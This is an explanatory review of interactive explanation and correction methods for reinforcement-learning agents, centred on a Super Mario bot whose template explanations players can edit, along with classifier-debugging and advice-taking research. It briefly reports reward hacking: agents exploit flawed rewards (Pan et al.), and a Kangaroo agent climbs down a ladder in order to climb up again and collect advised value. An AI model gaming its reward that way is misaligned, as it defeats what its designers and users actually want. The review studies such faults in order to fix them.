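# Two-way explanations for correcting reinforcement-learning agents

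## Background: learning agents, explanations and corrections

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Nobody writes the agent's behaviour as rules, so a user who dislikes an action can't correct it by changing a line of code. In a two-way explanation, the agent gives a reason for its action in words, and the user edits those words to change what the agent does next.

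Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, give an example from a clone of Super Mario Bros. The bot that controls Mario runs right, hits an enemy and dies. The player goes back to a moment before the collision and asks why the bot is running right. The answer follows a fixed template: because a nearby square is empty air and the closest enemy is far ahead, running right is certainly safe, so the plan is to run right and make progress. The player uses menus to edit this sentence so that the reason mentions only the enemy's position, the action is jumping right, and the goal is killing the enemy. After a few seconds of retraining, the bot jumps.

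The bot's answer was wrong because running right was not safe. Examining the agent's components separately helps show where such an error can occur and what an edit might change.

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), written (S, A, T, R). S is the set of the agent's possible states and A is the set of its possible actions. The transition function T gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward function R assigns a number to the agent's actions or the states it reaches, positive for those the designer wants and negative for those to avoid. A game has too many states to list, so designers describe them by features, named variables such as the distance to the nearest enemy.

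In a simplified version of the collision, with invented numbers, Mario faces an enemy and can run or jump. If he runs, he hits the enemy and dies with probability 0.9 and gets past it with probability 0.1. If he jumps, he gets past with probability 0.9 and dies with probability 0.1. The reward is 1 for getting past and −10 for dying, and the game ends either way. The expected reward is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.9 for running and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 for jumping.

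A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and the best policy here is to jump. In a real game, play continues after the jump, so the agent also has to consider later rewards. The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent expects from state s onward if it follows its policy. It is the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

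Agents are seldom given T. Some, including the Mario bot, estimate it from experience, and this estimate is their transition model. Others learn values directly from the rewards they receive, without a transition model.

### Two reasons for the same mistake

Suppose the agent runs at the enemy anyway. Its transition model may be wrong. If it met few enemies like this one in training, it might estimate the chance of a collision at 0.05, which makes running worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, more than jumping. Or the agent may estimate the collision accurately but have a faulty reward. Perhaps the designer wanted Mario to collect coins and made each one worth 10, and a coin lies just in front of the enemy, where Mario can only pick it up by running. Running is then worth 10 − 8.9 = 1.1, so the agent runs.

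A player watching the screen sees the same death in both cases, but the fix for one agent does little for the other. With the penalty for dying raised to 100, the agent with the faulty model still runs, because it now estimates that running is worth −4.05 and jumping −9.1. More practice doesn't help the coin collector, because its estimates were already right.

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi found a similar case. They trained eight new bots with reshaped rewards to see which of three faults would go away. Two bots kept all three faults, and the other six overcame every fault except running into the enemy. The researchers came to believe that an inexact transition model caused that fault and a misspecified reward caused the other two. They inferred the model's role from the failure of the reshaped rewards, and another reward might have worked, but their conclusion fits the arithmetic above.

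Most of the literature has focused on misspecified reward functions, which leave out or misweight something the user cares about. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, explained that misspecification happens easily because designers check a reward against the training situations they have in mind, and the agent later meets others. In four environments with deliberately flawed rewards, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. Some methods assume in advance that only the reward can be wrong. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (2021), for example, attributes all bad behaviour to a wrong reward function and assumes that the agent's model of the dynamics is correct.

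The user can be mistaken too. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) treats a reward as misspecified whenever the resulting policy fails to meet the user's expectations, which depend partly on what the user believes the agent can do. In its example, a supervisor has mixed up what some buttons do. No reward function would both lead the agent to the safe outcome and look right to that supervisor, so searching for the supervisor's "true" reward cannot succeed.

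### What people tell agents, and what they leave out

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person takes part in the agent's training. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021, first presented at a conference in 2020) covers work from 2010 to 2019 in robotics, game AI and human-computer interaction. The kinds of feedback it describes are still in use, and each conveys only part of the information a person could give.

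Evaluative feedback, in which a person judges the agent's last action "right" or "wrong", takes the least effort to give. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) builds on a scheme that weights each action by C^Δ × (1 − C)^−Δ, where Δ is the number of "right" verdicts on the action minus the number of "wrong" ones, and C is the probability that the trainer judges correctly. If C is 0.8, a single "right" makes an action four times as likely relative to an action with no verdicts. The paper's version estimates C for each of several trainers and asks for verdicts only where the agent is most uncertain. In tests on simulated diabetes patients, it increased the share of time during training that blood glucose stayed in the healthy range, from 60.6% to 88.6% for an adult. The trainers were also simulated, and gave correct verdicts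 between 30% and 90% of the time. Even with a perfect trainer, the agent cannot learn from a "wrong" whether the insulin dose was too large, too small or too late. According to Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's survey, real people also give verdicts late, so the agent has to guess which action they meant, and they tend to stop giving them once the agent seems to have learned.

A suggested action, such as "jump here", fills part of that gap but omits the circumstances that make jumping right. Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much those circumstances matter. In the underwater Atari game Seaquest, their agent could ask an expert for help five times. In one version of the experiment, the expert named only the action, such as moving up. In the other, the expert also named the condition that justified it, such as low oxygen, so that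 the agent could ignore nearby divers and the direction it was facing. The researchers scored the learned policies by how many rules of good play the policies satisfied. The score was 21% without advice, 44% with actions alone, and 75% with actions plus conditions. GPT-5 wrote the rules, so the score measures agreement with a language model's description of good play, but the game scores also rose, from 40 with actions alone to 110 with conditions.

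However, advice can go wrong when it states the condition under which it applies. In the game Kangaroo, Golivand and colleagues gave their agent the seemingly harmless advice to go up whenever it was on a ladder, and raised the estimated value of going up in that situation. The agent began climbing down the ladder so that it could climb up again.

Relative cues are more specific than verdicts but less specific than suggested actions. A cue such as "more to the left" gives a direction for improvement, but not a distance or a reason. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a model on such cues so that it could correct the agent's actions in new states. On a simulated billiards table, this method needed a fifth as many labels as good-or-bad scores to speed up learning by the same amount. In a navigation task for a four-legged robot, scores required almost ten times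 as many labels as cues, but demonstrations required the fewest, with 50 to 100 labels against 350 to 500 for cues. Programs supplied the feedback in all these comparisons. A person gave it only in a final test that ended with a real robot.

Demonstrations are the richest of the usual forms, since the person performs all or part of the task. They show the agent what to do but not why. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, describe a robot arm that learns to fetch a coffee cup. If a bowl always stands next to the cup during the demonstrations, "reach for the cup" and "reach for the place beside the bowl" fit the data equally well, and the robot may fail when the bowl is removed. To address this, they have the teacher put markers on the objects that matter and describe those objects in words.

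Preferences have the same weakness, but more severely. The person watches two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, and the agent fits a reward function that gives the chosen behaviours higher scores. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, point out that each choice carries at most one bit of information. Suppose a person who needs a box big enough for toys always sees a large red box and a small blue one, and always picks the large red one. A reward function based only on colour would fit every choice, but would later score a small red box above a large blue one. Adding the reason "because it picks up the large box" shows that the choice depended on size. Hwang and colleagues' method splits the numerical representation of each behaviour into a part that matches the stated reason and a remainder, and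 trains the reward so that the first part accounts for the choice. This made the learned reward up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of rival methods when the misleading cues changed. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collect reasons with less effort by having people tick tags such as "safe clearance" alongside their choice.

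People can also describe in general terms which situations are good or bad. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description across ten environments, and the descriptions generally led to the best agents. I think this is weak evidence about human users, because the simulated descriptions were made by averaging the true reward over groups of similar situations, which no person could do by eye.

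None of these forms of correction determines by itself which other situations the correction should apply to. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, note that many systems use a piece of advice once and then discard it. An earlier method stored the advice and reused it in similar states. But in one robot task it sorted camera images of 12,288 numbers each into just four groups, so advice for one situation could easily be applied to another that needed different advice. Liang and Cruz instead use a trained neural network to compare recent histories of states, and reuse an action only if the closest stored cases agree on it.

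Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's survey sorts systems by which part of the agent the feedback changes. A player's "jump here" could become an extra reward for jumping (reward shaping), a direct change to the policy, a push to try jumping more often while the agent explores, or a higher estimate in the value function. The survey found guided exploration the most efficient of these. It reported that reward shaping was easy for anyone in small grid worlds but had proved ineffective in a Mario game, even for experts. It also warned that results with simulated users can differ from results with people. It listed lack of transparency as an open problem, because people who cannot tell how an agent represents its surroundings may give it the wrong feedback.

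### Explanations and whether to trust them

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on the subject. A local explanation accounts for a single choice, such as why an agent playing Mario ran at a particular moment. A global explanation describes the whole policy, for example as a decision tree. Some policies can be understood directly. For others, researchers produce explanations after training, often by fitting a simpler surrogate model that imitates the agent.

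A contrastive explanation gives the reasons an agent chose one action instead of another. The Mario bot's explanation for not jumping right was that jumping would make no progress and was worse in the long run. The bot also reported that it would have jumped if a certain square had held a pipe. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the state that would change the action. Counterfactual explanations are especially useful to someone about to make a correction because they identify the feature the choice depends on.

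An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the action, even if what it says about the world is false. "Running right is certainly safe" was false in the game, but if the bot's transition model did contain that estimate, the sentence faithfully reported a mistaken model and let the player see where the mistake was. A surrogate can be unfaithful even when it closely matches the agent's choices, because it may reach them in a different way. A user who edits its explanation would then be correcting something that played no part in the agent's decision.

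### Six questions about any channel of explanation and correction

Systems that pass explanations and corrections between a person and an agent differ in many details. Six questions cover the differences that matter most for repair.

1. Who explains: the agent, the person or both?
2. In what vocabulary do they do it? The words might be feature names, slots in a fixed sentence or ordinary language.
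3. What may the person change? An edit could touch the action, the goal, the reason or something else in the explanation.
4. Which part of the agent does the change alter?
5. How widely does the change apply? The set of states in which a correction takes effect is its scope.
6. How does the person learn whether it worked?

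## Earlier systems: corrected text classifiers and agents that take advice

The idea of a learning agent whose explanations a person can edit comes from two lines of research. In one, people corrected the explanations of classifiers, programs that sort items such as emails into categories. In the other, people gave advice in words to reinforcement-learning agents, but the agents did not give explanations.

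### Asking a program why

The questions "why did you?" and "why didn't you?" come from work on debugging ordinary software. *Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) described a debugger that let users ask such questions directly. It worked inside Alice, a programming environment for building simple 3D worlds.

One participant in their user study was writing a Pac-Man game and expected Pac to shrink when a ghost touched him, but he didn't. She opened a menu of events that could have occurred and asked why Pac didn't resize. The debugger used its recording of the run to work backwards from the line that would have resized Pac to the condition that blocked it. Its diagram showed that Pac had already eaten the big dot, which by her own rules stopped the ghost from chasing him, so the code was correct and she had been wrong to expect him to shrink.

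Ko and Myers compared five participants who had the Whyline with four from an earlier study who did not. In six matching situations, the tool cut the time from failure to diagnosis by an average factor of 7.8. Its users finished an average of 3.2 of the six programming tasks in 90 minutes, compared with 2.25 for those without it. The groups were tiny and the researchers revised the tool between sessions, so the exact factor means little. One revision added "why didn't" questions after the first participant, whose version lacked them, decided that the tool was useless. In the researchers' earlier observations of Alice programmers, 68% of questions were "why didn't" questions.

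The Whyline helps programmers only with diagnosis. Once they know the cause, they fix the code themselves, but a learned model has no code to fix.

### Explaining a correction to a text classifier

*Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) proposed that explanations could take the place of the missing code. The program explains how it reached a decision, and the user explains where the reasoning went wrong. The prototype labelled passages of interview-style transcripts for researchers. A user who disagreed with a label could highlight the words that justified a different one, and the system added those words to its model with a high weight. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) adapted the Whyline to an email sorter. Users could ask nine questions, such as why a message would go to a certain folder,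 and could change the answers. The team already knew that letting users make changes was risky, because some users of an earlier prototype had made its predictions worse.

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, turned this experience into two sets of principles. The first covers explanations, which should be sound (true of the model) and complete (omitting nothing important) without overwhelming the user. The second covers correction. The user should be able to act on the explanation itself, undo any change and see the effect of each small step, and the system should always honour the feedback.

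These aims conflict because nobody can take in a complete account of a model that uses ten thousand words. The researchers therefore chose a simple model, a naive Bayes classifier, and started it with only ten words. In their tests, it did about as well with ten words as with fifty.

Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two topics, in the study hockey and baseball. For a message d and a topic c, the classifier computes a score

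Pr(c) × Pr(w₁ | c)^f₁ × Pr(w₂ | c)^f₂ × …

and picks the topic with the higher score. Pr(c) is the share of training messages that belong to the topic, and fₙ is the number of times word wₙ appears in the message. The probability of each word is

Pr(wₙ | c) = (pₙ + Fₙ) / (Σp + ΣF),

where Fₙ counts the word's appearances in the topic's training messages and the sums run over all the words in the model. The term pₙ normally equals 1. It works like an extra, imaginary appearance, and it keeps a word that has never appeared from reducing the whole score to zero.

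EluciDebug explains a prediction with a word cloud and a chart of the folder sizes. The cloud shows the message's words, and a larger word favours one topic more strongly. A separate panel lists every word in the model, with a bar for each topic. Users correct the classifier there by adding or removing words, or by dragging a bar up or down to change pₙ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ten words appear 40 times in total in each topic's training messages, and that "overtime" appears once in each. The probability of "overtime" is then (1 + 1) / (10 + 40) = 0.04 for both topics, so it has no influence. A user who knows that overtime belongs to hockey drags the hockey bar up until p is 9. The word's probability under hockey becomes (9 + 1) / (18 + 40), or about 0.17, so a single "overtime" favours hockey by a factor of 4.3. If the folders are the same size, the chance that a message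 with no other listed word is about hockey rises from 50% to 81%. As the user labels more messages, F grows, so EluciDebug raises p in proportion to keep the correction from fading.

The edit applies to every message, because the panel describes the whole model. Users cannot edit the word cloud for a single message. EluciDebug shows the result at once, with arrows beside predictions whose confidence has changed and a grey background on messages that have switched topic.

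Kulesza and colleagues tested the prototype on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Each had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people used the full system, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. The researchers measured accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the classifier puts messages in the wrong topic or misses messages that belong to a topic.

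| | Full EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.0034 | 0.0016 |
| Final F1, with the words in the interface | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1, retrained on all words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

Corrections were thus about twice as efficient as labels, but in the last comparison the group that could only label had the more accurate classifier. That group produced almost four times as many labels, and a classifier that could use every word benefited from them. Explaining corrections helped most when examples were scarce. For the same number of actions, the labels-only group never did better.

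The researchers reported the difference in test scores as a 52% gain in understanding. Most of the gain came from questions about words with no obvious link to a topic. It probably overstates what people had learned, because only those who had used the full system received a list of important words during the test. Most people in both groups got every question about folder size wrong, although the full system showed folder sizes in each explanation. People's test scores were only weakly correlated with the accuracy of their classifiers (0.28).

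### Right for the wrong reasons

Dragging a bar works because naive Bayes has one meaningful number for each word and topic, but a neural network has no such numbers to adjust. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) address this with CAIPI, a method that turns a corrected explanation into new training examples, which any classifier can learn from.

CAIPI is meant for models that are right for the wrong reasons. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) develops the method further and describes a network that recognised photographs of horses by a source tag in the corner. Its answers were often correct, so labels alone would not have exposed the fault.

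In each round, CAIPI picks an unlabelled item, predicts its label and explains the prediction using LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around that one item and reports which words or image regions mattered most. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If only the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have counted. For each marked part, CAIPI makes several copies of the item with that part changed but the same label, then retrains the classifier with the copies included.

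In a toy example from Teso and Kersting's questionnaire, a 3 × 3 black-and-white image is positive if both top corners are white. Suppose the centre square also happens to be white in every positive training image and black in every negative one. A classifier can then label every training image correctly by checking only the centre. Given a positive image, it predicts "positive" and the explanation highlights the centre, which the person marks as irrelevant. CAIPI copies the image, turns the centre black and labels the copy "positive". The centre rule now gets the copy wrong, while the corner rule gets both images right. But the person has only ruled out the centre. If the bottom-left square also matched the labels by chance, the classifier could switch to checking that, and the person would have to correct it again.

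LIME explains the classifier through a surrogate model, so it may name a part of the input that the classifier did not use. This matters less here than it would in EluciDebug, because if the marked part is irrelevant, the new copies have correct labels whether or not the classifier used it. The worst result is wasted effort.

To measure the effect on accuracy, the researchers used pictures of clothing with a small grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the type of clothing in training but was random in the test. Schramowski and colleagues report that an uncorrected network scored 97% in training and 48% in the test. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised the test score to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. A program supplied these corrections without error for every training image, which is far more than a person would do. The effect of corrections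 also depended on the classifier. On a puzzle where two rules fitted all the labels, Teso and Kersting's corrections steered one standard classifier towards whichever rule they chose but had little effect on another, which was poorly suited to rules that depend on only a few features.

A case from plant science is closer to real use. Schramowski and colleagues trained a network to detect disease in sugar beet leaves, and it reached 99% accuracy partly by using the gel under the leaf samples. They corrected it by adding a penalty during training, rather than by making copies, whenever its answer depended on regions that an expert had marked as irrelevant. Accuracy on the ordinary images fell to 95%. When the researchers replaced the background with the average colour of the training images, the corrected network scored 82% and the original 50%, no better than guessing. Someone who checks only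 accuracy on the ordinary images can therefore mistake a successful correction for a loss.

Explanations also affected whether people trusted a model. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three training sessions with identical images and predictions. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the system had learned the right rule. With explanations, 65% believed this when the highlights eventually fell on the correct squares, and 12% when they never did. The students only watched, so the study didn't test whether explanations helped them correct the model.

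*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than twenty methods for correcting models through explanations and concluded that no general method yet satisfied all the principles from the EluciDebug work.

### Advice to learning agents

People who advised reinforcement-learning agents, by contrast, mostly wanted to improve the agent's performance. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let an observer watch an agent and make suggestions at any time, but the observer had to write them in a simple programming language.

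Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, wanted agents to take advice in English. Their agents played keepaway, a part of simulated robot soccer in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. The player with the ball either holds it or passes to a teammate, and the team earns a reward for every moment it keeps possession. The researchers tested the two halves of the project separately. In one, a translator turned English sentences into CLang, a formal language for soccer coaches, and got about a third of new sentences completely right. In the other, the researchers gave the agents rules already written in CLang.

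Each rule has a condition and a recommended or forbidden action. One rule was to hold the ball if no opponent was within 8 metres. When a rule's condition is met, the system adds 2 to the agent's estimated value of a recommended action, or subtracts 2 for a forbidden one. The agent keeps learning from the total, so it can unlearn bad advice. Suppose it has correctly learned that holding the ball is worth 10. The advice raises the total to 12, but the agent still earns 10, so its learned estimate gradually drops to 8 and the total returns to 10.

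The advice to hold the ball and a rule about passing to a teammate in an empty quarter of the field clearly improved play. A rule about open passing lanes helped less, and a warning against passing along the edge gave no consistent benefit. None of the advice made the agents learn faster, which surprised the researchers. Combined rules usually did worse than single ones, perhaps because they recommended different actions at the same moment and cancelled each other out. The person giving the advice could not find out why, since the agent did not report which rules had applied or which it had unlearned.

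Rules of this kind still require exact conditions, and people rarely supply them. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, asked five people to explain how to play a Mario game. They said things like "jump on enemies", and none gave a distance, a speed or other number. The researchers therefore linked each piece of advice to a type of object rather than a state. The agent tries the advised action a set number of times in every situation that involves the object, then relies on what it has learned. An agent told to jump right at Goombas, a common enemy, found that this worked when the Goomba was ahead at a middle distance and failed when the Goomba was directly above.

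To tell advice from warnings, the researchers used a sentiment analysis program, which judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The program, trained on film reviews, mistook "There are holes in the ground you should jump over" for a warning. Judging the clauses of negative sentences separately raised accuracy on free-form explanations from 56% to 83%. The agents trained on answers from a form, where people chose an action for each pictured object, so the study did not test the full process from spoken advice to the agent's behaviour. After 400 rounds of training, Mario fell into 16% of chasms with the best participant's advice and 34% with no advice. The rate was also 34% with deliberately harmful advice, because the agent soon abandoned it. Mediocre advice could be harder to recover from, since it earned some reward and gave the agent less reason to look for something better.

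The agent could not use much of what the participants said, because it could take only the object and the action from their explanations. Many also gave reasons, such as jumping on an enemy "so you do not lose a life", and words about dying led the filter to classify good advice as negative. Participants also seemed to expect some sign that they had said enough, and their explanations trailed off awkwardly when none came. In their free explanations, nobody gave usable advice about chasms, the main cause of Mario's deaths. An agent that could report where it was failing might have prompted them to do so.

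### What changes when decisions follow one another

Combining the two lines of work requires more than adding EluciDebug's panel to a game-playing agent. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021) had people explain their feedback by marking parts of images. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, they wrote that researchers had until then studied such explanations only in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. When a program sorts email, the right answer for each message does not depend on how it sorted the last one. But an agent's actions affect what happens next, which changes both what it must explain and what a correction does.

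An action in a game can have delayed consequences. A jump that clears an enemy may land Mario in a chasm a second later, so the player would need more than a list of the features he responded to in order to understand why he jumped or whether it was a good idea. The explanation has to include what the agent expects to happen next. These delays also undermine CAIPI's copying trick. Changing an irrelevant square in an image doesn't change its label, but moving an enemy in a game may change everything that follows, and the agent has to keep playing to find out.

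Whether an agent's action is right also depends on its goal. With an enemy ahead, jumping over it suits a player who wants to finish quickly, and landing on it suits one who wants to kill enemies. This makes it harder to act on feedback. EluciDebug protects a user's edit from fading because the user decides what the right folder is. The soccer and Mario agents let advice fade when it earns less reward, which is sensible if the reward is correct, but an agent with a misspecified reward may unlearn what the user wanted. When Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's bot practises a corrected behaviour, its only reward is the goal that the player chose.

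Finally, a correction changes which states the agent reaches. Suppose a bot gets past the first enemy in one run out of ten, and after a correction in nine out of ten. It now reaches the next part of the level far more often, but its estimates for that part are based on the few earlier runs that got that far. It may make new mistakes there that have nothing to do with enemies. EluciDebug could show the effect of an edit by marking the messages that had changed folder, but a player has to watch the corrected bot continue through the level to see the effect of a correction.

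## How the Super Mario bot explains a decision

When a player asks about a decision, the Super Mario bot answers by filling in a sentence template. Some of the words it fills in come from the estimates behind the choice, and a player has more reason to trust these than the words that come from statistics that played no part in it.

### What the bot can perceive and do

The bot's state is a list of variables rather than the picture on the screen. Nine describe the terrain in a 3 × 3 grid near Mario, others give an enemy's horizontal and vertical distance in seven steps, and six are yes/no variables. The design comes from *MarioMix* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021), an earlier tool in which game designers chose ready-made playing styles for different parts of a level. In *MarioMix*, the grid could show platforms, coin blocks and coins, and one yes/no variable recorded whether there was a cliff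 in front of Mario.

There are ten actions. Mario can walk, run, jump or quick-jump to the left or right, jump on the spot, or do nothing.

Even this simplified picture of the game allows about 822 million states (4⁹ × 7² × 2⁶) if each square holds air, a platform, a coin block or a coin, and the bot tracks a single enemy. Most of these states never occur in a level, but many that do will come up only a few times in training.

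The variables also limit the bot's explanations, because it can only give reasons that it has a variable for. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's published lists of variables and actions have gaps, since their examples include pipes, ground and an action called "Down", none of which are listed.

### Filling in the sentence

The template is roughly "Because of [features], there is a [likelihood] chance that [action] is [safe or dangerous], so the plan is to take [action] to reach [goal]." The table shows how the bot fills it in for the collision described at the start, which the researchers label fault B1.

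| Slot | Content in B1 | Where the bot gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | A nearby square is air, and the closest enemy is far ahead | The most frequent features among states of similar value |
| Likelihood | Certain | A probability from the transition model, converted into a word |
| Safety | Safe | A label with two settings, "safe" and "dangerous" |
| Action | Run right | The policy |
| Goal | Make progress | The part of the reward that grows most in two seconds of simulated play |

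To choose the two features, the bot collects the states whose value is within about 5% of the current state's and finds the features that occur most often among them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current state is worth 100 and that 200 states are worth between 95 and 105. If a certain square is air in 180 of them, the enemy is far ahead in 150, and there are coins above Mario in 10, the bot will mention the square and the enemy in its sentence.

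The likelihood comes from the transition model. The bot uses fixed bands to turn each probability into a word such as "certain". A word is easier to read than a number, but it hides differences within the band. If "certain" covered probabilities of 95% and above, it would describe both an action that is safe 95% of the time and one that is safe 99.9% of the time. Mario would survive 20 such actions in a row 36% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second.

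The word also gives no hint of how much experience lies behind the estimate. The bot's explanations build on a framework that Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe in its fuller form. It analyses the records an agent keeps of its own experience, and it estimates transition probabilities by counting:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

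Here n(s, a) is the number of times the agent took action a in state s, and n(s, a, s′) is the number of times this led to state s′. An agent that had run right only twice from some state, and got past the enemy both times, would estimate its chance of getting past as 2/2, or 100%. Sequeira and Gervasio's framework therefore also identifies situations the agent has rarely met, partly so that the agent can ask a person for guidance there. The Mario bot's sentence has no slot for how often the agent has met a situation.

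To identify the goal of a decision, the program simulates the next two seconds and checks which component of the reward, such as progress through the level or killing enemies, increases most. This window is short, so the program could assign the wrong goal to a jump whose purpose becomes clear only after three seconds. In the user study of MarioMix, two professional game developers found clips averaging 2.5 seconds too short to judge a playing style.

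### Why this action and not another

A user who reads only about running right doesn't learn what was wrong with jumping. The psychologist Hilton, quoted in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), argued that every "why" question has an implicit "rather than". In a collection of questions that users would ask robots, *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) found that only 28% of the "why" questions stated this contrast explicitly.

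When the player asks "why", the Mario bot compares its action with the one it ranks second, which may not be the alternative the player had in mind. For example, someone who has just watched Mario run into an enemy probably wonders why he didn't jump, but the second-ranked action might be walking right. The player can then ask "why didn't" and name an action, and the bot uses that one for the comparison instead.

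The answer to such a question also follows a pattern. The bot can say that the other action is worse in the long run, that it is more likely to end in death, and that the bot would have chosen it if one feature had a different value. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's poster shows two cases. The original bot ran right, and when asked why it didn't jump on the spot, it gave the first two reasons but no feature. After a correction, which the system stores as a small extra policy called a policy patch, the bot jumped. When asked why it didn't run right, it now added that it would have run right if the variable for the enemy's vertical distance had the value "no". This helps the person who made the correction see a condition under which the new behaviour would stop.

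Some of the bot's answers in the poster use codes such as "b3" and "b2" for enemy distances, so a player has to learn what the codes mean before judging whether the reason makes sense.

### What the sentence reveals about the collision

Just before Mario ran into an enemy in B1, the bot's explanation was that running right was certainly safe. This was false, but if it accurately reported the bot's estimate, the error is a clue to what the bot misjudged.

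The coin-collecting bot from the earlier example correctly predicts that running right will kill Mario, so its sentence would label that action "dangerous", and its goal might be collecting coins. A player should suspect the bot's predictions if Mario dies after an action labeled "safe", and its goal if the bot takes an action it labeled "dangerous".

A single death isn't enough to tell whether the transition model is wrong, since an action that is safe 95% of the time still kills Mario about once in 20 tries. With B1, though, there is further evidence that the model is at fault, because Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's reshaped rewards failed.

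The two features in the sentence are less helpful, because they don't tell the player when the bot misjudges the danger. According to the researchers, coins above Mario trigger B1, but the explanation mentioned only a square of air and the distance to the enemy. Coins in that position may be rare, which would account for both the fault and the omission. A rare situation gives the transition model few examples to learn from, and a feature that is rare among states of similar value can't be one of the two most frequent. If so, the method will tend to leave out the unusual circumstances in which a bot is most likely to be wrong.

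Neither the safety label nor the goal would expose a fault in the variables themselves. Sequeira and Gervasio trained agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Each agent's state recorded only what was visible in each of four directions, such as "car" or "log". One agent could see cars up to 60 pixels away in its own lane, and another up to 140 pixels, with a similar difference for neighbouring lanes. The agent that saw further did much worse, reaching level 2.0 on average instead of 4.6, and it lost most of its lives by running out of moves. Its "car" could mean a vehicle that was still far away. An explanation from either agent would use the same word, without showing that it covered too many different situations.

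### Frequent features and actual causes

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi write that their method "exposes the thinking procedure of the learning agent". This fairly describes some slots but not others.

The likelihood is the part of the explanation that can best be called the bot's "thinking". The bot works out its policy from its transition model, so if the word "certain" comes from that model, it reports something that helped to produce the action. Even so, "thinking" may suggest too much. Sequeira and Gervasio point out that a trained agent usually follows its policy without reasoning about its future, and that anything resembling reasoning happened during training. They also present the elements their framework extracts as material that helps people interpret an agent, and state that these elements are not explanations.

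The goal slot is weaker because it holds the reward that grows most, which may not be the reward that determined the bot's choice. Suppose that in the next two seconds, running right would earn 8 points for progress and 5 for coins, while jumping right would earn 8 for progress and nothing for coins. The bot runs because of the coins, but the explanation gives progress as the goal because it is the larger gain. To find the reward that made the difference, the program would have to subtract one action's gains from the other's separately for each reward.

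The features are the weakest part of the explanation, because the bot selects them without testing whether they affect its choice. States of similar value can require different actions. For example, a state in which Mario should run and one in which he should jump may both be worth 100, so the features they share can't explain why he ran.

One could test an explanation by changing one feature, keeping the rest the same, and seeing what the bot does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), though it deals with a different kind of system, uses this idea to define faithfulness by two conditions. Agreement requires that the importance an explanation gives each feature predict what happens when that feature is changed. Validity requires that the changed inputs be of a kind the model was trained on, since its behaviour on other inputs reveals little. To check the B1 sentence,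 one could remove the coins above Mario and ask the bot to choose again, then put them back and change the square of air. If only the first change stopped the bot from running into the enemy, the sentence would have named the wrong feature.

Plausible explanations can fail tests like this. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. According to a well-known account, trained agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim at it. The maps seemed to support this because they highlighted the tunnel, but when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting did not reliably follow it.

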